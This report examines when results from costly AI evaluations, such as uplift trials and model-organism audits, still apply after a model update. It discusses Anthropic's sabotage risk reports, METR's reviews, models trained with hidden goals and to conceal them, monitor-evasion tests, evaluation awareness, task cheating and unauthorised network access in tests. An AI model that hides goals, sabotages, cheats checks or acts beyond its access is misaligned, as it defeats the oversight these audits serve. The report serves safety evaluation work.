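# Reusing costly AI evaluations, such as uplift studies and model organism exercises, after a model is updated

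## What costly evaluations measure and why their results are reused

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, with the right software around them, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers evaluate a model to help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Most evaluations are automated benchmarks, in which a computer gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model for little more than the price of the computing time.

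Human uplift studies and model organism exercises are especially costly AI evaluations. A human uplift study compares people who have access to an AI model with people who don't, to measure how much access changes their performance on a task. A model organism exercise tests whether auditors or their tools would notice a flaw that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists both as evaluation methods. Either can take months, and developers change their models faster than that, so they often apply an old result to a new model. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the result was evidence for and what has changed since.

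### Human uplift studies

Most uplift studies are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless example. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first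 message left out information the model needed.

Benchmarks predicted these results poorly. Bean and colleagues selected medical exam questions that matched their scenarios, and the models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. When a language model played the participants, the results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

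In safety work the task is usually a harmful one, or a safe stand-in for it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means people do twice as well with the model. If people can do the task only with the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible.

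These evaluations are expensive mostly because of the people they require. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies, with samples from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants and a median of 110. One had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers studying attackers cannot recruit real ones, so they use students or professionals as proxies. Laboratory work adds to the expense. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a programme of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks with 153 participants. During those weeks, two of the companies supplying the models released new ones. Discussing reviewers who ask about a different model, one expert told Paskov and colleagues, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just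 rerun." The researchers would have to find a new group of participants.

### Model organism exercises

In AI, a "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the flaw or the tests for it. The term comes from biology, where it means a well-studied species such as the laboratory mouse, but the AI version is more like a strain of mice bred to develop a disease. In both cases, the engineered condition may not resemble the one that arises by itself.

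Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of these models from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had displayed it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again, by two methods, not to confess. A language model acting as an automated investigator then questioned each one and submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools.

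That investigator was a program, but other exercises also use people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an automated agent together picked out three sabotaging models from among five. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, lists the cost of human researcher time as one of the two main obstacles to such audits. Training special models that nobody intends to deploy adds to the expense.

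### What a result depends on

Each result from these studies describes one test setup, and the product name in the report identifies only part of that setup.

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Any further training makes a new version. That includes post-training, the fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follow the first large training run. A developer can change the version without changing the model's name. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity study when "the same exact model" began to refuse more requests, and the researchers no longer had access to the earlier snapshot.

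A test result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The harness has settings, including how long the model may reason, which filters screen its answers, and what its standing instructions are. A model with the same weights can do more in a better harness. The result depends too on elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out the most the model can do. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, counts all such changes as distance from the original result, because one model label can cover materially different systems.

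Results also depend on the participants and the comparison condition. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those who had a language model reached the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and those without one in 32.4%. This is close to the opposite of what Bean and colleagues found with the general public. The tasks also differed, so the users' training cannot explain the whole difference, but nobody could have inferred either result from the other. What the control group may use matters just as much, since uplift is always relative to some existing tool. In a model organism exercise, the auditors and their tools play the role of the participants, and a weaker auditor would produce a lower detection rate on the same models.

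Finally, the result depends on when the study is run. People become better at using AI, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift now but succeed at the same task after six months of learning. The control group also does better as free tools improve, so the measured uplift of a new model can shrink while the absolute harm a person could do with it grows. Another expert called this a "boiling frog" problem.

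Reusing a result means applying it to a case in which the model version, the harness and its settings, the people or their comparison condition, or the date has changed. By this definition, a developer that alters nothing and cites last year's trial is reusing it, because the date has changed, but usually much more has changed. Anthropic made an explicit case for reuse in 2025, when it judged the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low and argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the outside evaluator METR, examined that argument.

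Readers reuse results as well, often without noticing. Iacono reviewed 40 language model studies that appeared within a single year. In 35 of them, at least one of the model families tested already had a public successor when the study came out. Only seven gave an identifier precise enough to establish which version was tested, and three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies by hand, worked alone and relied heavily on a language model in the research, so the counts cannot be read as rates for the field. They do suggest that researchers rarely repeat a study after an update.

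Repeating everything wouldn't make sense either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a 2026 paper on when evaluation results extend to new cases, argues that researchers can often keep task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, but need new evidence for claims about a model's output once the tested build changes materially. Rapid turnover may make new evidence impractical to collect, but the old evidence still doesn't apply by default. On this view, whoever wants to reuse a result has to show that it still applies, which seems right because many things can change at once.

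Developers usually try to meet the burden with cheap tests. A proxy benchmark is an automated test whose score stands in for a result that is expensive to measure. A bridging test is a cheap test that a developer runs on both the old and new versions to support applying the old result to the new version. The Code of Practice has a related concept, the safe reference model, which is an already assessed model that a developer may compare another model against. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that human trials can be used for spot checks and to follow up worrying forecasts. But their survey of public studies on harmful tasks contains only nine uplift ratios, spread over several tasks, which is very little data for fitting such a model. The medical trial is also a reason not to assume that benchmark scores predict uplift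 before anyone has measured the relationship.

### Capability, propensity and detection

Costly evaluations can support claims about capability, propensity or detection, and an update can invalidate one of these claims without affecting another. A capability claim is about what a model is able to do, such as "This model cannot guide a novice through growing a virus." A propensity claim is about what a model tends to do, such as "This model does not deceive its users." A detection claim, such as "Our audit would have caught a hidden goal," is about the test rather than the model.

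Claims about the limits of a capability fail when the model improves or when the same model is used under better conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues list tool access, more computing time per answer, fine-tuning for a speciality and user practice among the things that could raise uplift. Sometimes the original measurement was too low because the testers elicited the capability poorly or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

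A model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, Anthropic said it was mainly interested in "model propensities for harmful action". A short round of post-training, or a new set of standing instructions, may change how readily a model refuses or flatters without making it any better or worse at biology. A bridging test made of biology questions would then miss the change. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further difficulty because it may change how the model behaves. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one did, the same reassuring score can be weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

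Uplift studies measure a model's ability to help and its willingness to help together. A person gets help from a model only if the model is able to give it and does not refuse, so a lower uplift figure after an update might reflect lost ability (unlikely), new refusals, or a filter in the harness. A developer that wants to reuse the figure has to know which of these caused the drop.

For detection, the best evidence is how much results varied within AuditBench, where the 14 behaviours stayed the same and only the training recipe differed. When models had learned their flaw from documents, the best tool brought the investigator's success rate to 86.6% under the milder of the two forms of training against confession. When models had learned it from example conversations, the same kind of tool helped only modestly, and the benefit largely disappeared under the stronger form. Tools that read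 a model's internal workings helped somewhat with document-trained models under the milder form and hardly at all with conversation-trained ones. So whether an audit could catch hidden loyalties depended on how the model had acquired them. A deployed model acquires any flaws it has by some third route. If a developer changes that route in an update, the old detection rate may no longer apply, even if the new model behaves as well as the old one. Treutlein and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to current Claude models and overt sabotage of the company, which they say their audit would probably catch.

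### Why null results carry over less well

Suppose a trial finds that a model gives novices real help with something dangerous, and the developer then offers a stronger successor to the same users with the same safeguards. There is reason to suspect, even without a second trial, that the successor helps too, because it can most likely explain whatever the old model could. If the trial instead found no help, the successor's greater ability, which the developer was aiming for, is the thing most likely to overturn that result.

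Figures that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from Anthropic's published reports show how this can go. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. The ratio was 1.5 for people using Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.7 for those using Sonnet 4, neither of them statistically significant, and 2.5 for those using Opus 4, which was. A developer that had tested only Sonnet 3.7 and carried "no significant uplift" over to Opus 4 would have been wrong. I would not lean on the exact numbers, since the survey could find no sample sizes for this trial,

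 and a significant result beside a non-significant one does not by itself prove that two models differ. The system card for Sonnet 3.7 had also reported a significant ratio of 2.1 on a task with the same description. Measurements that vary this much call for wide margins in either direction.

A null result can be weak evidence even about the model that was tested. "No significant difference" may mean that the model makes no difference, or that the trial had too few participants to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore call for equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance the smallest uplift that would matter and then check whether the data rule out an uplift that large. Without such a test, a null result does not establish a safety margin that could absorb added uplift from a successor model. A trial also follows only one route to a harmful outcome, and one expert pointed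 out to Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

The asymmetry has limits and depends heavily on the condition about access and safeguards. An old finding of dangerous help can become obsolete if the developer adds effective filters, or if the control group gets better tools, because uplift is measured against that group. The asymmetry is weak or absent for propensity, because developers train bad habits out of models as well as into them, so neither a good result nor a bad one settles how the next version will behave. The asymmetry does apply to detection. Auditors who missed a flaw in one model would probably miss it in a model that hides it better, but finding it in the first model doesn't show that they would find it in the second.

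Developers also carry forward classifications, which need not be based on a measurement. As a precaution, a developer that cannot rule out dangerous help may place a model in a stricter risk category and apply that category's safeguards. It can extend that category to the next model without claiming anything about how much either model helps anyone. If the precaution turns out to be unnecessary, the developer has wasted some effort and inconvenienced some users. Reusing a low uplift measurement to keep a new model in a lenient category is riskier, because an error there leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm in trials. To move a model out of the stricter category, a developer needs a null result, meaning evidence that this particular version does not give the help in question.

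## Anthropic's model organism exercises across successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its Claude models will sabotage the organisations that use them. Sabotage here means that a model, on its own initiative, uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Since the first report, in 2025, Anthropic has supported its risk assessments partly with model organism exercises. The exercises in that report and in the February 2026 reports used older or weaker models than the one being assessed.

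Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an alignment assessment, or audit, that looks for dangerous goals using simulated scenarios, automated questioning and human review. If the audit finds nothing, either the model has no such goals or the audit missed them. Model organism exercises help assess how likely the audit is to miss such goals, but their value for a new model depends on whether its flaws would be as easy to find as those in the model organisms.

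### The 2025 pilot report

Anthropic (2025) wrote the first report as a pilot, mainly about Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It claimed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The exercises supported the claim about goals. Anthropic had run two by then, on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the audit of Opus 4 included the methods that had caught the flaws planted in those two models. Anthropic called this "prima facie evidence" that the audit could detect such behaviour. It did not think it had found every concerning behaviour in Opus 4, and it relied on the exercises only for broad patterns of behaviour or motivation.

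Anthropic also argued that if its audits had large gaps, models would behave in surprising ways in real use, and it had not seen this with earlier models such as Sonnet 3.7. Tests of Opus 4 after its release, using new or improved methods, also mostly agreed with the audit. The most worrying new finding was that Opus 4 tended to go along with simulated users who had serious delusions. The original assessment had looked at this briefly and found the model's responses largely encouraging, because it gently disputed the delusions early in a conversation. It did so less reliably in longer conversations. Anthropic judged this irrelevant to sabotage, but it is a small example of a reassuring result that did not hold in conditions the test hadn't covered.

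Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's own deployment so that it could reuse the pilot. Opus 4.1 met the pilot's conditions for reuse, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic had already released those two models when it finalised the report in October 2025.

Anthropic reported that an internal review team and METR both endorsed its risk assessment but doubted some of the evidence. One of METR's doubts concerned the model organism exercises. It was not surprised that auditors, especially those with access to the training data, had found flaws so broad, common and easy to trigger, and it thought this was little evidence of whether they would find subtler or rarer ones. METR classed the problem as minor because it did not expect it to change the conclusion. It also agreed that the assessment covered Opus 4.1, but it relied on information about the two models that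 Anthropic had redacted from the public version, so outside readers cannot check the basis for extending the result from one version to the next.

### Four exercises behind the case for Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 listed four exercises.

| Models with the planted flaw | How researchers produced it | Who audited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Fine-tuning for subtle misalignment, with extensive work to make the flaw hard to discover | Human investigators | They found the behaviour and its cause |
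| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024 version) | Instructions to show ten different odd behaviours | An automated audit alone | It identified 7 of 10 |
| Four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 | Realistic variants of Anthropic's own training process | An automated audit, then a brief human review | The audit rated all four as less aligned than their baselines, and the review found highly concerning deception in all four |
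| Three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training on examples of sabotage, with no training to conceal it | A human working with an automated agent | They identified all three and cleared two benign models |

Anthropic concluded that its methods catch "at least the large majority" of the concerning behaviours it had studied, at least in these weaker models. The counts support this, but the details are less reassuring. One of the three behaviours that the automated audit missed in Sonnet 3.5 was passive underperformance on research, which an auditor could mistake for ordinary weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that this behaviour was relevant to the sabotage it was trying to rule out. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, the human review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baseline models, and Anthropic attributed this to how it had trained them. The automated audit succeeded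 in that exercise by comparing against a baseline, but an auditor of a real new model can compare it only with its predecessors.

Researchers worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find only in the exercise on Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the models. The strongest, Sonnet 4.5, had flaws that researchers had not trained it to conceal. No exercise combined a strong model with a well-hidden flaw, the combination that matters most for a model like Opus 4.6.

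Anthropic did not run any of the four exercises on Opus 4.6 either. It wrote that it had refined its methods since those exercises and expected its current assessments to be substantially more effective. It also wrote that it had not fully repeated them with its newest auditing tools, or on model organisms built from its most capable models, which it considered the most likely to evade detection. It hoped to study more capable models in future.

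Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers all the company's models and is the first in a series that Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. It repeats the passage on the exercises almost word for word. Both documents refer to "three major exercises" but list four. Anthropic gave the same rating, very low but not negligible, without adding a new exercise to support it.

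### The overt-saboteur audit

The Sonnet 4.5 exercise is the most recent of the four and the closest to a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues started from a version of Sonnet 4.5 that already had internal knowledge of Anthropic. To make three saboteurs, they took real examples of work inside the company and had a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic write the responses. They then removed the instructions and trained on the resulting examples. They trained one saboteur on blatant sabotage and the other two on examples meant to be subtle. One of those two was also trained on invented documents that supplied a motive. The two benign models were the starting version and a copy trained further on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.

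An automated agent then questioned all five models with the settings Anthropic uses before a real release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

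The agent's own report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, the blatant one. The agent had almost always noted the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The automated part of the audit takes little work to rerun on a new model, but on these models it would have caught one saboteur instead of three. A developer that reran only that part would be testing a weaker audit than the one it relies on.

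The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5. The test was easier in other respects, because the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more to find, and all of them sometimes sabotaged openly. Some of the incriminating statements came from techniques that may work only on models trained in this artificial way, although the auditor also found open sabotage in every saboteur. The researchers leave three harder cases to future work: models that only underperform in ways that look like honest mistakes, models trained to hide their goals, and models that notice when they are being tested.

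The exercise also cannot give a precise detection rate. If the three saboteurs were independent draws from the same population, three catches in three attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. One auditor did all the judging. Still, the result is good evidence that the audit can catch an open saboteur of about this strength, which is what Treutlein and colleagues set out to test.

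### How Anthropic applied the results to Opus 4.6

Anthropic built its case for Opus 4.6 on four claims:

1. A model that it trains by its current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has too little ability to reason in secret and to carry out long plans to do ambitious harm under the company's safeguards.

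Anthropic considered none of the first three claims sufficient alone. The exercises support Claim 3, along with evidence about the model's mistakes on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage unnoticed, and several weeks of researchers' time spent examining its internal workings. Anthropic also drew on its model organism work for Claim 1. Its researchers had found it difficult to produce a model with a coherent or well-hidden bad goal even when they tried, so small departures from normal training seemed unlikely to produce one by accident. That work mostly used models from Haiku 3.5 through Sonnet 4. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was more capable and coherent but still counted the difficulty as some evidence.

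Anthropic checks each model's skill at concealment with cheaper tests, which in effect act as bridging tests between the old exercises and the new model. In the main one, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its ordinary task, and a monitor tries to catch it. For the pilot report, Anthropic could not get Opus 4 to perform competently, even after some fine-tuning. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when it could reason at length in text that the monitor could read, an increase over recent models, and in 16% without such reasoning.

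Anthropic argued that a model with a real hidden goal and this level of skill would still almost certainly get caught, presumably because it would have to succeed many times. That is plausible for sabotage that takes many steps. But the test had no human baseline and no score defined as worrying, and Anthropic made only a light effort to bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic also tested whether a model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice, but had so little success with this test that it placed no confidence in the result. That left only one test, on which scores were rising, to connect the old exercises to Opus 4.6.

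METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the SHADE-Arena runs had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more suspicious that other experiments contained unnoticed errors. METR also thought further training could raise the score. Its own preliminary results suggested that, with reasoning turned off, Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring, and METR thought Opus 4.6 probably could too.

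Anthropic also relied on the similarity between successive models. It had deployed Opus 4.5 widely, had seen no sign of coherent bad goals in that deployment, and considered Opus 4.6 similar enough in training and capability that a dramatic difference in its goals was unlikely. Anthropic wrote that this reasoning could not show that all future models are safe, because it depends on long experience with a predecessor that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. It also accepted that a model could in principle behave well for months to avoid being caught, but thought this very unlikely at current capability levels without earlier failures that would have given a warning.

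### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR reviewed a February 11 draft of the Opus 4.6 report and a March 3 revision. Both times it agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. In the later review, METR also agreed with three of the four claims. It was "Uncertain" about Claim 3, the one the exercises support, and wrote that the pieces of evidence together did not make a convincing case for it.

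Part of the doubt came from misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though its checks for the two models were not identical. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This cheating does not amount to a hidden plan, and METR did not treat it as one, but an audit that misses mild problems may also be missing similar but more severe ones.

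In its first review, METR also judged the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 significant enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for empirical support, such as earlier experiments in which changes of a similar size had made little difference to behaviour. In the updated review, it called the changes "plausibly" significant enough. METR had seen private information about these changes, and it reworded one minor point to reveal less about them when Anthropic checked the text before publication. Again, the public cannot see how large the changes were.

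The doubt about Claim 3 matters most for three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered: widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. Anthropic named the model's lack of bad intentions as a strong protection against these three. It rated its monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against data poisoning and weak protection against the other two. METR singled out Anthropic's arguments about the same three routes as weakened by their reliance on the alignment assessment. For routes that require complex actions, such as a model copying itself out of the company, METR agreed with Anthropic without significant reservations.

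METR's other major objection concerned the limits of the model's abilities, which the argument for reuse also depends on. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

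With these two supports weakened, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. It did not say how much less confident, or that the conclusion would have changed. An outside reviewer working a month after release can use this evidence, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it yet. Anthropic had to decide based on the audit, the old exercises and the comparison with the previous model.

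The record of those weeks was also less complete than it sounds. For outside customers, Anthropic's only monitoring for sabotage was reports that users or researchers chose to send in. Inside the company, automatic monitoring of its coding tool covered at least a 10% sample of most users' prompts, but Anthropic had not tested these monitors end to end. METR recommended raising the coverage to nearly 100%.

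METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic had a general right to veto publication while the review process was in its trial stage. METR wants to narrow that right to the removal of sensitive details. Even so, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that another part of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

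METR mostly agreed that Anthropic could extend the low rating for sabotage to similar future models. It also wanted a condition from the 2025 pilot, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale, because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage. A result can therefore stop applying to an unchanged model if another major developer starts using it on a large scale.

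### Why evaluation awareness makes old exercises expire

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an audit can find flaws only in the conversations the model doesn't recognise as tests. Suppose a flaw would otherwise appear in 1% of conversations, and an audit produces 2,100 of them, as the saboteur audit did. On average, 21 transcripts would show the flaw if the model recognised none of the conversations as tests, about 20 if it recognised 5%, and only about one if it recognised 95%. In the last case, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the audit would contain no example at all. The 1% and the recognition rates are invented, and the calculation treats conversations as independent, which real ones are not. But it shows how the same audit, with the same tools and people, can lose most of its power because the model has changed.

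The only percentage in the reports is from 2025, when Anthropic found clear written signs that Opus 4 suspected a test in about 5% of its audit conversations, and saw little change in behaviour when it did. This average may understate the problem. Opus 4 usually became suspicious because someone had put a language model in a position to take high-stakes actions, so awareness was probably more common in the scenarios that matter most for sabotage. METR also argued that a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, in which case a count of written signs gives only a minimum. METR rated this issue as significant, but its objection to the exercises themselves as minor.

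By the time Anthropic finalised the pilot, it had seen warning signs in the evaluation awareness of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about being in training or under test about as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that this had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, mainly on how readily it went along with harmful requests, whereas the effect had seemed negligible for Opus 4. Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, but considered it adequately managed for the time being.

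Anthropic had taken several steps to manage models' awareness of being tested. It ran most of its important tests both normally and with changes to the model's internal activity meant to suppress the belief that it was being tested. It used the real instructions and tools of its coding product in many scenarios, discarded unrealistic turns, and drew on data from actual use. METR still expected models to recognise the artificial scenarios, and considered the results not very informative until Anthropic measured how often this happened and what difference it made.

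These countermeasures improve the audit of the new model, but they do not update the old exercises. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any of their saboteurs to recognise an audit. One saboteur's written reasoning raised the possibility that it was being tested, but the same passage, which the auditor could read, also stated its goal of sabotage. An exercise with such a model measures how well auditors find a flaw when the model does little to hide it. Anthropic would need a model organism that behaves differently when tested to learn how well the current audit works on models that do so.

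### How the rating changed in the summer of 2026

Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" through several stronger models. Its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The update again includes the exercises in its argument, this time when discussing the alignment assessment, and separately discusses the model's capacity to keep secrets and to take careful, decisive action. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) first described the risk as "low" in the summary, but corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text.

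Seven weeks later, Anthropic did raise the rating. Its August 14 Risk Report puts the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations at "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given them internet access. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests, in which testers had given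 it internet access on purpose.

These incidents did not show that the exercises were wrong, because a model can break into a system while pursuing its assigned task, without any hidden goal for an audit to find. Raising the rating still seems reasonable, because the argument for "very low" depends on many judgements about how similar one model is to another. An unexpected real-world event is a reason to trust such judgements less, even if nobody yet knows which one was mistaken.

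Evidence from real events also requires fewer assumptions than results carried over from an earlier model's exercise. When Mythos 5 acts without authorisation on the live internet, that is evidence about Mythos 5 whether or not it resembles Sonnet 4.5. A period without incidents is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because it counts only if someone would have noticed an incident.

Anthropic did not notice a fourth incident until August, about seven months after it happened. To find the first three, Anthropic (2026) had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered while gathering material for METR. They included a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic, when it rated that model's risk as very low in February,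 nor METR, when it took some confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents, could take this incident into account. METR's statement was still accurate, because the incident took place in a test and not in public use.

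## Biology uplift trials and the models that came after them

Uplift studies, like model organism exercises, can go out of date. This matters a great deal in biology, because companies and governments count AI help with biological weapons among the most important emerging risks, and most public uplift trials on harmful tasks are about that risk.

The largest trial in a physical laboratory ran in the summer of 2025. Developers have released stronger models since then, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model. Estimates of how much a current model would help a novice in the laboratory therefore have to rely on the 2025 result, cheaper tests, or both.

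### The 2025 wet-lab trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little experience of wet-lab work (hands-on work with biological or chemical material), and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests and answers. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals, a stocked laboratory, safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

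The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with model access did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either, although the group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was statistically significant. With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could be due to chance.

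People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. These results are stronger evidence that models helped somewhat than the completion rates are that they didn't, because so few people in either group finished.

The low completion rates also left the trial much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, while experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

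The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical analysis, which they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that model access makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62, more than a doubling (the 95% credible interval). If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the models of mid-2025 at least doubled success on a typical task.

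How reassuring this is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The wet-lab trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect on a typical task, at least for those models and users, but poor evidence against a twofold effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

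The trial measured the effect of eight weeks of access to a changing selection of models, which participants could switch between as they liked. The researchers added GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the model group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. However, a developer cannot extract a figure for Opus 4 from the result and apply it to a successor.

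### What carries over to a 2026 model

Whether a null result still applies after an update depends partly on why it was null. If novices failed because laboratory work takes manual skill that no text can teach, a model that writes better answers might not help them much more. But if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result no longer applies once the advice improves.

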